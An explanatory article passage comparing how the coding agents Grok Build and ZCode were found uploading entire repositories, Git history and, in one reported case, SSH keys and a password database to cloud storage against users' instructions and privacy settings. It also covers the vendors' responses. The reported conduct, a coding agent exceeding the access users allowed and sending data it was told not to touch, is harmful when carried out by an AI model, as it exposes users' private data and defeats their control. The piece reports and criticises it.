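xAI had caused a similar outcry in July with Grok Build, then the name of its terminal coding agent alone. A researcher who publishes as cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files. Grok Build uploaded the entire repository to Google Cloud anyway, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. cereblab intercepted the upload, opened the copy and recovered a specially marked file that the agent had orders not to read, along with the complete Git history.

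cereblab also tested a 12 GB repository full of files that the model never read. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Grok Build sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much. Caijing repeats this as the ratio between what Grok Build uploaded and what a coding task needs. But the ratio depends on the test, and a smaller repository would have produced a smaller one. The figure is better evidence that the uploads had nothing to do with the task than a measure of ordinary use.

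| | ZCode | Grok Build |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | September 2026, by ferstar | July 2026, by cereblab |
| Destination | Alibaba Cloud | Google Cloud |
| Git history | Included | Included |
| Effect of the privacy switches | Didn't stop the uploads | Didn't stop the uploads |
| Could the researcher open the package? | No | Yes |
| Largest upload the researcher documented | About 15 KB | 5.10 GiB |
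| Outside check of the storage | CAICT and NSFOCUS | None reported |

The evidence against Grok Build is stronger, because cereblab captured a large upload and could read its contents. ferstar couldn't decrypt his own ZCode package, so he had to infer what was in it from a file list and the application's code. Some of Grok Build's uploads also contained much more than code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports that one user ran it in a home folder and watched it upload SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password database, documents and photographs.

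xAI and Z.ai responded similarly. xAI turned off the uploads, Elon Musk promised that the data would be "completely and utterly deleted", and the company published Grok Build's code within about a day. Z.ai took three days to publish its code but also brought in outside reviewers.

Z.ai had less excuse, however, because the Grok Build affair had shown two months earlier how programmers would react to hidden uploads of whole repositories. Z.ai could have checked its own product then and turned the uploads off. Instead, two days before ferstar's discovery, it was still reducing their memory use.
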